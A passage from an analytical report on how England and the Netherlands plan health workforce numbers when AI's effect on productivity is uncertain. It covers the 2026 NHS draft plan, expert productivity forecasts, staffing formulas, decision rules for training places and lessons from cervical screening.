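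The autumn passed without a plan, but in May 2026 the Financial Times saw a draft. According to pharmaphorum's *Doctors dismayed by report of NHS AI proposal*, staff numbers would grow by 1.1% to 2% a year, instead of the 2.6% to 2.9% in the 2023 plan. Starting from 1.4 million, the old rates lead to between 1.81 and 1.86 million staff after ten years, and the new ones to between 1.56 and 1.71 million. (The old rates are lower than the 3.4% to 3.7% a year that the National Audit Office's totals imply, probably because the two count staff differently.)

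The case for slower growth was partly financial. The draft called the 2023 targets "a path to financial ruin". It also said that the number of doctors had risen by 50% in a decade without better access or outcomes for patients. According to the draft, the NHS would need less growth if it treated more people at home or in local clinics and used technology better, and AI could "completely substitute" for some roles. Pulse's *NHS workforce plan must ensure GP numbers rise at faster rate* adds that the draft allowed for up to 23% more GPs than the 2023 plan, at the expense of hospital staff.

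The King's Fund, a health think tank, considers slower growth a valid political choice if the government can support it with realistic evidence on productivity. The 2023 plan was also risky, because its expansion of training was at the upper limit of what NHS England thought theoretically possible.

### The objections from doctors and nurses

The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, called the draft a gamble in *NHS workforce plan appears to be a "massive, dangerous gamble" on AI* (2026). Its workforce lead, Amit Kochhar, accepts that AI can help doctors but not that it can replace them. He also doubts that the NHS can introduce AI well, because some hospitals still struggle with decades-old technology. He notes that the UK has 3.4 doctors per 1,000 people and Germany has 4.6, but this comparison doesn't show how many doctors the UK needs.

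In June six organisations, including the BMA and the Royal College of Nursing (RCN), asked the government to pause the plan. The RCN's *NHS workforce plan ‘must be paused’* (2026) contains their letter and says that the growth in nurses over a decade would fall to 50,000, from between 170,000 and 190,000. All six speak for people who work in health care, and the unions among them have an interest in more posts. But several of their objections are about the calculation, and a planner can test those without taking sides.

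The model should not assume that today's workforce is the right size. The 2023 plan started from a shortfall of about 150,000 FTE. If that shortfall is real and demand grows 2% a year faster than productivity, leaving it out lowers the ten-year forecast by more than 180,000 FTE.

The letter also warns that moving care out of hospitals may open "a new market" instead of replacing hospital visits. The telemedicine studies give good reason to take this risk of induced demand seriously, at least for services open to anyone.

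The six organisations also fear that the plan will overstate what AI can do in the near term. The trials of AI scribes support this concern, but provide little evidence about what better software could do by 2035.

Kochhar's own evidence complicates the argument for training more doctors. He says many doctors, including fully qualified GPs, are underemployed or out of work. If so, the NHS lacks money to employ doctors as well as doctors themselves, and extra training places alone would not increase the number treating patients. Staff growth had almost stopped before the draft appeared. By the RCN's analysis, the NHS in England added only 1,200 staff in the year to March 2026, while even the draft's lowest growth rate would add about 15,000 a year.

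### A plan delayed into 2027

In July 2026 Streeting's successor, James Murray, said the plan would come "shortly". The department's top official told MPs that possible political change had influenced the delay, according to Pulse's *‘Refreshed’ NHS workforce plan delayed again due to ‘potential political change’*.

On 28 October the chancellor, John Healey, used his budget to announce a review of NHS productivity and AI. *Budget 2026* (Pye, 2026) quotes its aim as giving staff time "with patients, not admin". The Topol Review expressed the same hope in 2019. Giving staff more time with patients does not by itself reduce the number of staff the NHS needs.

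By November 2026 England had its third health secretary of the year, Yvette Cooper. On 3 December PoliticsHome's *The NHS workforce debate is focused on the wrong questions* (2026) reported that the workforce plan was expected in the new year. If ministers publish it before the productivity review is finished, they will have to choose a productivity rate without the review's evidence.

The government also wants 92% of patients to wait no more than 18 weeks for non-urgent hospital care by 2029, a target that The Health Foundation calls challenging. Much of any early productivity gain will have to go into meeting this target, so that part cannot also be used to reduce staff numbers. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) concludes that the government's competing demands make the NHS unlikely to achieve any of its goals.

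### What 14 experts expected

Planners can use expert elicitation instead of a single rate, with each estimate given as a probability range. On 2 July 2025 the Strategy Unit, an NHS analysis team, held a one-day workshop on NHS productivity with the Health Foundation. *10-Year Productivity Forecast for the English NHS* (Cook, de Lacy and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

1. The organisers defined what they wanted to forecast, which took up a good part of the session. They used the official measure of productivity, which divides the amount of care by all the inputs that go into it and makes no adjustment for quality.

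2. The experts practised on five questions whose answers the organisers knew. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and practice shows them how often the truth falls outside.

3. In the first round, each expert worked in silence for 30 minutes and gave a "surprisingly low" and a "surprisingly high" growth rate, with reasons. These are the 10th and 90th percentiles, so the expert sees one chance in ten that the result will be below the range and one in ten that it will be above.

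4. In the second round, they studied everyone's anonymous answers, talked for 30 minutes and revised their own in silence. Nine of the 14 changed their forecast. Six of them lowered their average and three raised it.

5. The organisers turned each range into a bell curve and averaged the 14 curves, giving each the same weight. A range of −1% to 3%, for example, becomes a curve with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points (2 ÷ 1.28).

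The last step averages whole curves, so disagreement between the experts widens the final range, whereas it would not have shown in a single number agreed by a committee.

After this exercise, the organisers also asked how fast productivity would grow if the government and the health service funded technology and supported its adoption.

| Mean growth per year (10th to 90th percentile) | First five years | Next five years | All ten years |
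|---|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 0.7% (−1.1% to 2.4%) | 1.4% (−0.4% to 3.5%) | 1.0% (−0.7% to 2.7%) |
| Technology funded and adopted | 1.4% (−0.4% to 3.7%) | 3.0% (0.2% to 6.9%) | 2.2% (0.0% to 5.0%) |

The experts' mean forecast of 1.0% a year over ten years is more hopeful than it looks, because it equals the best ten-year average for NHS productivity growth between 1995 and 2023. Even so, they gave only a 15% chance of growth exceeding the government's target of 2% a year in the first five years. The six experts from hospitals and other providers, the four from government bodies and the four researchers had almost the same ten-year mean, although those from providers were the least certain.

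The experts often attributed low growth to exhausted staff, sicker patients, old buildings and governments that take money from investment budgets to cover running costs. These reasons have little to do with how good the technology is. The experts who hoped for high growth often expected technology to cut paperwork, but several thought this would take more than five years.

The 2.2% figure is less reliable than the 1.0% figure. It comes from 13 experts, as one had left. They had 20 minutes and a single round, with no discussion, and had just seen summaries of how technology could help, which may have raised their estimates. Worse, they interpreted the question differently. One expert left out the possibility of AI taking over diagnostic or clinical tasks, and another counted care delivered by AI as equal to care delivered by people. A second round would probably have revealed these differences.

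The 2.2% is also only what might happen if the NHS funds and adopts the technology, and a planner still has to judge how likely that is. The £10 billion programme that Aldane describes is some evidence that the funding will be there, but much weaker evidence that staff will use the tools.

### How many staff depend on the rate

The formula turns these rates into staff. With 1.4 million FTE today and demand growing by 3% a year, the results after ten years are:

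| Productivity growth per year | Source of the rate | Staff needed (FTE) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7% | Low end of the main forecast | 2.02 million |
| 0.8% | 2023 plan, from 2027-28 | 1.74 million |
| 1.0% | Mean of the main forecast | 1.70 million |
| 2.0% | Government target | 1.54 million |
| 2.2% | Mean if technology is funded and adopted | 1.51 million |
| 2.7% | High end of the main forecast | 1.44 million |
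| 5.0% | High end if technology is funded and adopted | 1.16 million |

The two means are 190,000 FTE apart. Each tenth of a percentage point in the productivity assumption changes the required workforce by about 17,000 FTE, which is more than the number of FTE doctors in England's A&E departments. The NHS needs fewer people than it has now only at the bottom of the table.

Planners can also use the formula to work out the productivity growth a plan assumes. If demand grows by 3% a year, staff growth of 2% requires productivity growth of about 1.0%, which matches the experts' mean. Staff growth of 1.1%, the lowest rate in the draft, requires about 1.9%. If the pooled forecast is roughly bell-shaped, the experts gave productivity growth that high about one chance in four. The upper end of the draft's range for staff growth therefore looks reasonable, but the lower end depends on technology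 raising productivity faster than the experts' mean forecast or on demand growing more slowly than 3%.

A shortfall would be harder to correct than in the past. Recruiting abroad has been the quickest way to fill a gap that a forecast missed, but the health plan cuts international recruitment to less than 10% of new joiners, according to Nuffield Trust's *Plan B*. *Plan B* also reports that 30% of nurses in the English NHS have a non-UK nationality.

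### Total productivity is not labour productivity

All of these results assume that a 1% gain in productivity means 1% more care per worker. But the experts forecast the official measure of total productivity, which is the amount of care divided by all inputs, including staff, medicines and equipment. The staffing formula instead needs labour productivity, the amount of care per FTE.

Suppose a clinic spends £6 million a year on 100 FTE staff and £4 million on everything else. It buys AI for £300,000 a year and can then treat the same number of patients with 95 FTE, which saves £300,000 in pay. The clinic still uses £10 million of inputs, so its total productivity has not changed. But its labour productivity has risen by 5.3%, so a planner who forecast staffing from total productivity alone would have trained too many people.

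If the clinic instead cuts medicine waste by £300,000, its total productivity rises by about 3%, but it still needs the same number of staff.

Labour productivity grows faster than total productivity when equipment and software increase faster than staff, so the experts' 1.0% may understate AI's effect on staffing. If the NHS keeps hiring while it cuts investment, the 1.0% may overstate that effect. The Office for National Statistics, which produces the official figures, does not calculate workforce productivity separately. The National Audit Office advised NHS England to find out how much staff, buildings and technology each contribute before choosing a rate.

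Planners also have to count the same things in demand as in output. If a conversation with a chatbot counts as a consultation, measured productivity could rise sharply while clinicians see as many patients as before. The formula would then show a large fall in the number of staff needed unless the planner also added those conversations to demand. Software that prevents an unnecessary appointment reduces the need for staff without raising measured productivity, so its effect belongs in the demand term.

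### Old trends and a panel from 2025

The past rate of productivity growth depends heavily on the years a planner chooses. Cook and colleagues gave their experts official figures showing annual growth of 0.3% from 1995/96 to 2010/11, 1.3% from then until 2018/19, and −1.8% over the next four years. All three periods came before the NHS had much generative AI.

The period of 1.3% productivity growth supports both sides of the argument about the draft. In those years, growth in staff and other inputs fell from 4.5% a year to 2.1%, while the amount of care still grew by 3.4% a year. A finance ministry could conclude that the NHS becomes more productive when it can't hire freely. A nurse who worked through those years might answer that the NHS achieved this by wearing out its staff and buildings, which contributed to the poor results afterwards. Productivity figures can't show which explanation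 is right, especially since the later years include the pandemic.

The workshop has a different weakness, its date. In the year or so after it, the best AI agents went from completing hardly any of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to about two in five. The experts could not have known this, and none of the 14 had a job title connected with developing AI. Their mean estimate for the second five years may well be too low.

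Raising the productivity forecast in proportion to the models' progress would be a mistake, because the experts said that old buildings and overworked staff held back productivity, and a better model fixes neither problem. The Health Foundation's commission on NHS productivity, which the workshop was meant to inform, published its final report in September 2026. *Breaking the cycle* (Health Foundation, 2026) blames short-term planning, fragmented accountability and needless complexity. The improvement in AI since 2025 is therefore a stronger reason to raise the top of the range for the 2030s than to raise the forecast for the next few years.

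Repeating the workshop would take a day. Planners should ask the experts about care per FTE, include people who build AI and people who have tried to introduce it on a ward, and give the technology scenario two full rounds. They should also ask separately about AI that assists staff and AI that handles cases alone, so that the experts no longer average the two without noticing.

### Comparing the national rate with a single service

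A planner can also check a national productivity growth rate against a calculation for one service. In the invented outpatient service, the central case cut staff time per visit from 30 minutes to 29.2 over ten years, raising labour productivity by only 0.3% a year. The high-saving case raises it by about 1.8% a year. If AI handled a quarter of visits and staff spent three minutes reviewing each one, productivity would rise by 2.6% a year, assuming those visits would otherwise have taken as long as the rest.

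NHS England expected technology and better buildings to raise productivity by 0.5% to 1% a year, which is two to four times the central case. A national rate of 2% a year is possible with AI that only assists staff, but it would require savings close to the high-saving case in most services, or large gains from other sources. If officials who propose such a rate expect neither, they are counting on AI to handle some cases in place of staff and should say which ones.

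Using one productivity rate for the whole NHS also makes it hard to see where staff will be needed. In the 2023 model, demand grows from 2025-26 by 1.4% a year for hospital admissions, 3% for primary care, 4.2% for mental health services and 5.1% for first outpatient appointments. If productivity rises by 1% a year in all of them, admissions will need 4% more staff after ten years and first outpatient appointments 49% more. AI will not save the same share of time in each service, since an outpatient doctor writes a letter after almost every visit, while a nurse on a night shift spends much of it at the bedside. With separate rates, planners could assume the largest AI savings where the evidence for them is best, and could see whether a plan relied on saving time in services where nobody has yet measured any savings.

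## Deciding training places and roles before the answer is known

A ministry has to set next year's training intake long before anyone knows how much work AI will save. The number may turn out to be wrong, so the ministry can decide whether it would rather risk training too many people or too few.

### What a missing worker costs, and a surplus one

Shops use a simple rule to decide how much to order when they don't know how much they will sell. Planners can use it for staff:

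percentile to plan for = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost)

If being one worker short costs three times as much as having one too many, the planner chooses the 75th percentile of the forecast staffing need, because 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. That number of staff has a 75% chance of being enough. For the outpatient service, where about 80% of the simulated estimates fell between 150 and 170 FTE, it is about 165 FTE.

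The rule comes from considering one post at a time. At the 75th percentile, there is a one in four chance that the service will need another post. Adding one therefore avoids an expected cost of 0.75 (a quarter of 3) and adds an expected cost of 0.75 (three quarters of 1). Another post lowers the total expected cost below that percentile and raises it above.

The costs of a shortage and a surplus are hard to agree on. A hospital that lacks a doctor may hire a temporary one, and the Nuffield Trust warns that planning for too few staff could increase an already high bill for temporary staff. Suppose this cover costs £60,000 a year more than a salary, and a surplus doctor who moves abroad costs the state £20,000 a year in wasted training. The ratio of shortage cost to surplus cost is then three to one. But a finance ministry that has promised every graduate a job might put the cost of a surplus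 doctor at £100,000. The same rule then gives the 38th percentile, or fewer than 158 FTE for the outpatient service. A patient who can't get an operation would put the cost of a shortage much higher.

The rule also assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of missing workers. A ward may cope without one nurse in ten but have to close beds without three in ten, so large shortages deserve more weight than the formula gives them. The rule also needs probabilities, and nobody has a good basis for saying whether AI has a 10% or a 50% chance of handling many consultations alone by 2036.

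### Choosing without probabilities

A regret table lists the loss from each choice in each scenario and needs no probabilities. *Ten years of health workforce planning in the Netherlands* (Van Greuningen, Batenburg and Van der Velden, 2012) provides real numbers for such a table. Dutch planners used 2009 data to estimate how many GPs the country would need in 2019. Based on population change and a small existing shortage, they estimated 7,807 full-time equivalents. Adding experts' estimates for illness, patients' expectations, technology and other trends raised the figure to 9,056. Assuming that some of that work moved to staff such as nurse practitioners lowered it to 8,512.

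In the table below, each surplus FTE carries a penalty of 1 and each missing FTE a penalty of 3. These penalties and the intake of 816 are invented.

| New GP trainees a year | GPs in 2019 (FTE) | Loss if need is 7,807 | Loss if need is 8,512 | Loss if need is 9,056 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 476 | 7,807 | 0 | 2,115 | 3,747 | 3,747 |
| 614 (no change) | 8,187 | 380 | 975 | 2,607 | 2,607 |
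| 732 | 8,512 | 705 | 0 | 1,632 | 1,632 |
| 816 | 8,744 | 937 | 232 | 936 | 937 |
| 929 | 9,056 | 1,249 | 544 | 0 | 1,249 |

An intake of 816 has the smallest worst-case loss. It isn't exactly right in any of the three scenarios, but it avoids a large error in all of them. If a surplus were as bad as a shortage, this method would give about 703 instead. A planner who considered the three scenarios equally likely could return to the percentile rule, which gives 929, the intake with the lowest average loss.

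The result depends heavily on which scenarios the planner includes. Adding one in which AI reduces the highest need by 28%, to 6,500 FTE, would lower the compromise from 816 places to about 697, however unlikely that scenario was. Planners should therefore include an extreme scenario only if somebody can explain how it would happen. They should also publish the table so others can see which scenario determined the result.

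### Sorting decisions by lead time

Some decisions are much easier to correct than others.

| Decision | Delay before it affects staffing | How easily it reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Medical school places | 9 to 16 years | Hard: many intakes have started before anyone sees the error |
| Specialist training places | 3 years for a Dutch GP, longer for most hospital specialists | Fairly hard: the intake can change every year, but those in training carry on |
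| Nurse training places | 3 to 4 years | Fairly hard, for the same reason |
| Short conversion courses | Months to two years | Easy |
| Temporary posts and overtime | Days to months | Very easy, but each hour costs more |

In the percentile rule, the harm from a shortage depends partly on how long it takes to fill the gap. An employer can replace a missing care worker within weeks if the pay is good enough, but a missing surgeon may leave a gap for a decade. It therefore makes sense to plan for a high percentile for surgeons and one nearer the middle for care workers, even if a day without either does equal harm.

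Planners can cover the top of the forecast range with decisions that are easy to reverse. Suppose a hospital group will need between 900 and 1,100 nurses in five years. It could train enough nurses to fill 1,000 posts, reserve 60 places on short courses that bring former nurses back into practice, and cover the last 40 posts with temporary staff. If AI saves the expected time, the group never uses the reserve. The reserve still costs money, because someone has to keep teachers and clinical placements available in years when nobody needs them.

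Keeping nurses in post can also work faster than training more. According to the Nuffield Trust, about one in five nurses leaves NHS hospital and community services within the first two years, compared with one in ten midwives. Reducing that loss from 20% to 15% would keep 50 more of every 1,000 new nurses. The NHS would need to train about 63 more graduates to get the same gain. Retention measures are also safer while the effect of AI is unknown, because a government can end them without stranding students halfway through a degree.

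### Broad training and retraining

The King's Fund's *Securing the NHS workforce for the future* warns that technology may make some skills redundant before trainees enter the workforce. This risk is a better reason to change what people learn than to train fewer of them. A country could fix the number of medical students now, give them broad early training and decide several years later how many should become radiologists or geriatricians.

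Suppose two specialties are each forecast to need 1,000 doctors, with a standard deviation of 100. Planning for the 75th percentile in each takes about 2,135 doctors. If doctors can move between the two and the forecast errors are unrelated, 2,095 give the same protection, because a shortage in one specialty will often coincide with a surplus in the other. But if AI reduces the work in both by a similar amount, the errors move together and flexible training doesn't reduce the number needed. Flexible training helps most when it covers jobs that AI is likely to affect differently, such as reading scans and performing procedures by hand.

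There is little evidence on how well such flexibility works. The Netherlands has introduced modular training for specialised nurses and medical support staff. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a minister expects the modules to make staff easier to redeploy and retain, but says their effect on staffing estimates is not yet clear (*Arbeidsmarktbeleid en opleidingen zorgsector*, 2026). The government also plans a shorter route from 2028 for a limited number of experienced psychologists who have long been waiting for further training, and is still studying how to do this safely.

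Later specialisation also fails if doctors don't choose the fields that need them. The Dutch letter describes persistent trouble persuading newly qualified doctors to become GPs or specialists in the care of older people, and some training places in these fields stay empty. A country that postpones specialisation must be able to influence doctors' choices through pay, working conditions or the number of places in other specialties.

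### England's cervical screening laboratories

Retraining also has to start early enough. England learned this when a new test for human papillomavirus (HPV), which is present in 99.7% of cervical cancers, replaced most of the microscope work in cervical screening.

Laboratory staff used to examine every cervical screening sample under a microscope for abnormal cells, a job called cytology. In 2016 the UK National Screening Committee recommended testing for HPV first. A machine does that test, and staff then examine only the samples that contain the virus. This would cut cytology work by about 85%. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the management of health screening* (2019) reports that the number of laboratories would fall to nine from 48, which had about 1,100 staff between them. If staffing fell in line with the work, about 165 of those jobs would remain.

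The programme still needed nearly all its workers until the switch, but each had a good reason to leave early, before hundreds of colleagues started looking for similar jobs. Simon Stevens, then head of NHS England, told MPs that staff had "voted with their feet" (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2019). Some laboratories had only one or two people doing this work, and when one left, it was very hard to recruit a replacement for a job that would soon disappear. *The Biomedical Scientist* reports that many staff did not follow the work when it moved to large centres because they found the centres hard to reach.

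Public Health England had anticipated this in April 2017, when it estimated that early departures could leave 400,000 samples waiting by March 2018 if nobody managed the problem. The health service moved samples to laboratories under less pressure, and some laboratories introduced HPV testing early.

| Date | Samples waiting | Women who got results within 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Not reported | 99% |
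| March 2018 | 152,742 | 33% |
| October 2018 | 97,628 | 61% |
| December 2018 | Not reported | 55% |

The backlog stayed well below 400,000, so these measures probably helped. But in March 2018, two thirds of women were still getting their results late. In one part of Derbyshire, only 568 of 27,500 letters went out on time over a year. The programme screened about 61,000 women a week, so a 5% shortfall in laboratory capacity would have been enough to create a backlog of 152,742 samples in 50 weeks.

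Departures may not explain the whole decline. The share of results on time had already fallen to 69% by March 2016, when the recommendation was at most a few months old. Stevens also objected to the word "backlog", because laboratories always have some samples in progress. But the Public Accounts Committee's *Adult health screening* (2019) reports that the roughly 98,000 samples had waited more than 14 days. Mike Richards, who was reviewing cancer screening, told MPs that an eight-week wait would not worry him clinically, although he considered it poor service.

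The Committee was "extremely doubtful" that the switch would happen on time, but it did, on 2 December 2019. NHS England (2021) told the Committee that it had cleared the backlog.

Australia had a similar problem, but its employers acted too early. Laboratories cut their cytology staff before a planned switch to primary HPV screening on 1 May 2017. A new national register was late, and the switch moved to 1 December. Bavor, Brotherton and colleagues (2023), in *The early impacts of primary HPV cervical screening implementation in Australia*, interviewed people involved in the change. One laboratory had to hire and train less experienced screeners to keep going. Some staff then failed quality checks, and the laboratory had to review a whole year's work. The government subsidised laboratories to maintain the old service. Quick retraining can fill a gap, but it takes up experienced staff's time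 when they are scarce.

England could have paid people to stay until the switch. A bonus of £10,000 for each of the 1,100 staff would have cost £11 million, or about £3.50 for each woman screened in 2017-18. This might not have been enough, especially for someone with a permanent job offer elsewhere. A guarantee of another laboratory job, with paid retraining, might have mattered more.

The forecast that the technology would replace the work was right in cervical screening, but a forecast about AI could drive staff away from work that software never takes over. Governments should therefore be careful about announcing that AI will replace a role. If they do, the announcement should also say who will still be needed, until when, and what help they will get.

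### Applications to radiology

If forecasts put students off a profession, a predicted surplus could turn into a shortage. Surveys suggest that AI puts some medical students off radiology. In *Attitudes and perceptions of Thai medical students regarding artificial intelligence in radiology*, about 28% said AI made them less likely to consider the specialty, but 44% disagreed. *Knowledge and Perceptions of AI Among Medical Students in Morocco* found that 56% were disinclined to choose specialties that AI would strongly affect. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence-assisted medical imaging education* cites a survey in German-speaking Switzerland, in which 26% of students who did not plan to become radiologists gave AI as one of their reasons.

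These are stated intentions, and some of the students would never have applied anyway. In the UK, the number of applicants for each first-year radiology post nearly tripled between 2013 and 2025. Applications therefore did not collapse, although we don't know how many people would have applied without the predictions.

NVvR / NVNG's *Voorbereiding input voor nieuwe raming Capaciteitsorgaan* (2025), a submission from the Dutch associations for radiology and nuclear medicine, reports that fewer people are applying for trainee posts and fellowships and that 10% to 15% of trainees drop out. It links young specialists' thoughts of leaving to heavy on-call duties and responsibility, and does not cite AI as a cause.

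A loss of interest does the most damage where applicants are already scarce. If 28% of applicants disappeared, a specialty with 11 applicants per post would still have about eight. A specialty with 1.1 per post would have about 0.8, leaving about a fifth of its posts empty.

### The Dutch three-year cycle

The Netherlands limits the damage from an inaccurate forecast by making a new one about every three years. An independent body, the Capaciteitsorgaan, advises the government on how many people to train. Medical professions, training institutions and health insurers founded it in 1999, and all three have a say in its estimates. Their interests partly offset each other. Insurers like to have plenty of specialists because competition can lower prices, professional bodies worry about too much competition, and training institutions want stable student numbers.

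Experts from the three groups give percentages for trends that population data can't predict. For 2009 to 2019, they expected new technology to raise the need for GPs by 1%, greater efficiency to lower it by 2%, and the transfer of work to less highly trained staff to lower it by 6%. That last estimate alone reduced the recommended intake from 929 to 732, or by 21%, because the whole correction has to come from new trainees. An AI saving of a few percent can therefore justify a large change in training places, but planners would make that change wrongly if they misjudged the saving.

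Van Greuningen and colleagues judge the first ten years a success for GPs. The estimated unmet need fell from 5% in 2000 to almost zero in 2010, vacancies were low, and the share of GPs still looking for the kind of practice they wanted fell slightly, from 7.2% to 6.5%. The number of residents per FTE GP changed little, from 2,483 to 2,350. One of the researchers helped design the model, and the study had no comparison country, so the planning may not explain all of the improvement. The balance did not last, and the minister's 2026 letter refers to a current shortage of GPs.

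The Capaciteitsorgaan's newest estimates, from December 2025, cover the intakes of 2027 to 2029. They leave out the effect of technical innovation because the Capaciteitsorgaan thinks it may affect staffing but can't yet estimate by how much. The radiologists had told it something similar in October 2024. They expected gradual adoption for five years and a larger effect in perhaps five to ten years, and said nobody could yet predict what that would mean for the number of radiologists. They also pointed out that AI can shorten MRI scans by up to half, which means more scans for radiologists to read where patients are waiting.

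Planners who leave AI out are in effect assuming it has no effect. This is less dangerous with the three-year cycle than it would be in a ten-year plan. The government has accepted the advice to train 1,028 GPs a year. If the proportions from 2009 still held, overlooking a 6% saving would create about 220 too many places a year, or 650 before the next estimate. A range of, say, 0% to 10% would still be better than assuming zero, because it would show which training places depend on the size of the saving.

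By contrast, a separate letter to the Dutch Tweede Kamer describes a labour market scenario in which care needs 90,000 fewer workers by the end of 2028 than it otherwise would, partly because of AI. The researchers took that figure from political agreements and did not test whether it was feasible.

Even with regular estimates, ministers still have to decide how many training places to fund. The government accepted the numbers for hospital specialists in full for 2027, but plans to cut €110 million a year from their training budget starting in 2029. It funded fewer places for one group of psychologists than the Capaciteitsorgaan had advised, because it did not want these psychologists to take over work that less highly trained colleagues already do. It had not yet decided whether to increase medical school places from 2,984 to 3,330, which would cost €97.7 million a year.

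The King's Fund recommends a review every two years for England, where the replacement for the 2023 workforce plan is still unpublished. More frequent reviews let planners catch errors sooner but can make the training intake less stable. Limiting the change at each review to perhaps 10% would protect universities and teaching hospitals from sudden swings, although a government should be able to override the limit when the evidence is strong.

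### Signposts

A signpost is a measurable sign, chosen in advance, that triggers a change of plan. The thresholds below are starting points that each country would have to adjust to its own data.

| Signpost | Data source | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged minutes per case | Record systems, including evening work, plus timed samples | Down 5% from the base year for two years, with no rise in repeat visits | Put the measured saving into the next estimate |
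| Cases closed without a clinician | Payment claims and service records | 5% of a service's cases for a full year | Calculate these cases separately; pause growth in the intake until the next estimate |
| Vacancies | Funded posts empty for three months; new graduates without a post after a year | Either figure above 8% | If posts are empty, open conversion courses; if graduates lack posts, check budgets before cutting the intake |
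| Job adverts | Advert databases | An occupation's share of care adverts falls by a quarter in a year | Investigate; leave long training unchanged |
| Law on sign-off | Legislation, payment rules and professional guidance | Software may close a type of case that used to need approval | Make a new estimate for that service within six months |
| Independent test results | Trials in ordinary services, run by people who don't sell the tool | Two trials find 20% less total staff time, checking included, with no loss of safety | Give the high-saving scenario more weight |
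| Applications and resignations | Training bodies and payrolls | Fewer than 1.5 applicants per place, or resignations up by a quarter | Offer retention pay and guaranteed retraining |

Vacancies are the easiest of these to misread. British radiology departments have reported a severe shortage and a recruitment freeze at the same time, so a low number of open posts may only mean that hospitals can't afford to hire. Job adverts react quickly, but they also rise and fall with budgets, so the table lists them only as a reason to investigate.

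A signpost is useful only if it appears before the decision it is supposed to change. If minutes per case fall in 2029, planners can still adjust the 2030 nursing intake, which will qualify from about 2033. Someone who enters medical school in 2030 may not become a consultant until the 2040s, so planners have to rely more on early signs, such as trials and changes in the law, when they set medical school places.

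A new AI model that does well on a public benchmark should then be tried in a working service, because the benchmark doesn't measure how long staff spend checking its output or what they do with the minutes saved. The threshold for minutes per case requires two years of data because a fall in a single year may be due to chance. If random variation alone would produce a 5% fall in one year out of ten, it would do so two years running only about once in a hundred, provided the years are independent. Waiting for the second year delays the decision by a year, which is acceptable for temporary posts but a serious drawback for specialist training.

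Planners should write down the thresholds, the responses and the person responsible for each before the data arrive. Otherwise a finance ministry that wants a smaller pay bill and a union that wants more posts can each argue afterwards that the threshold should have been different.
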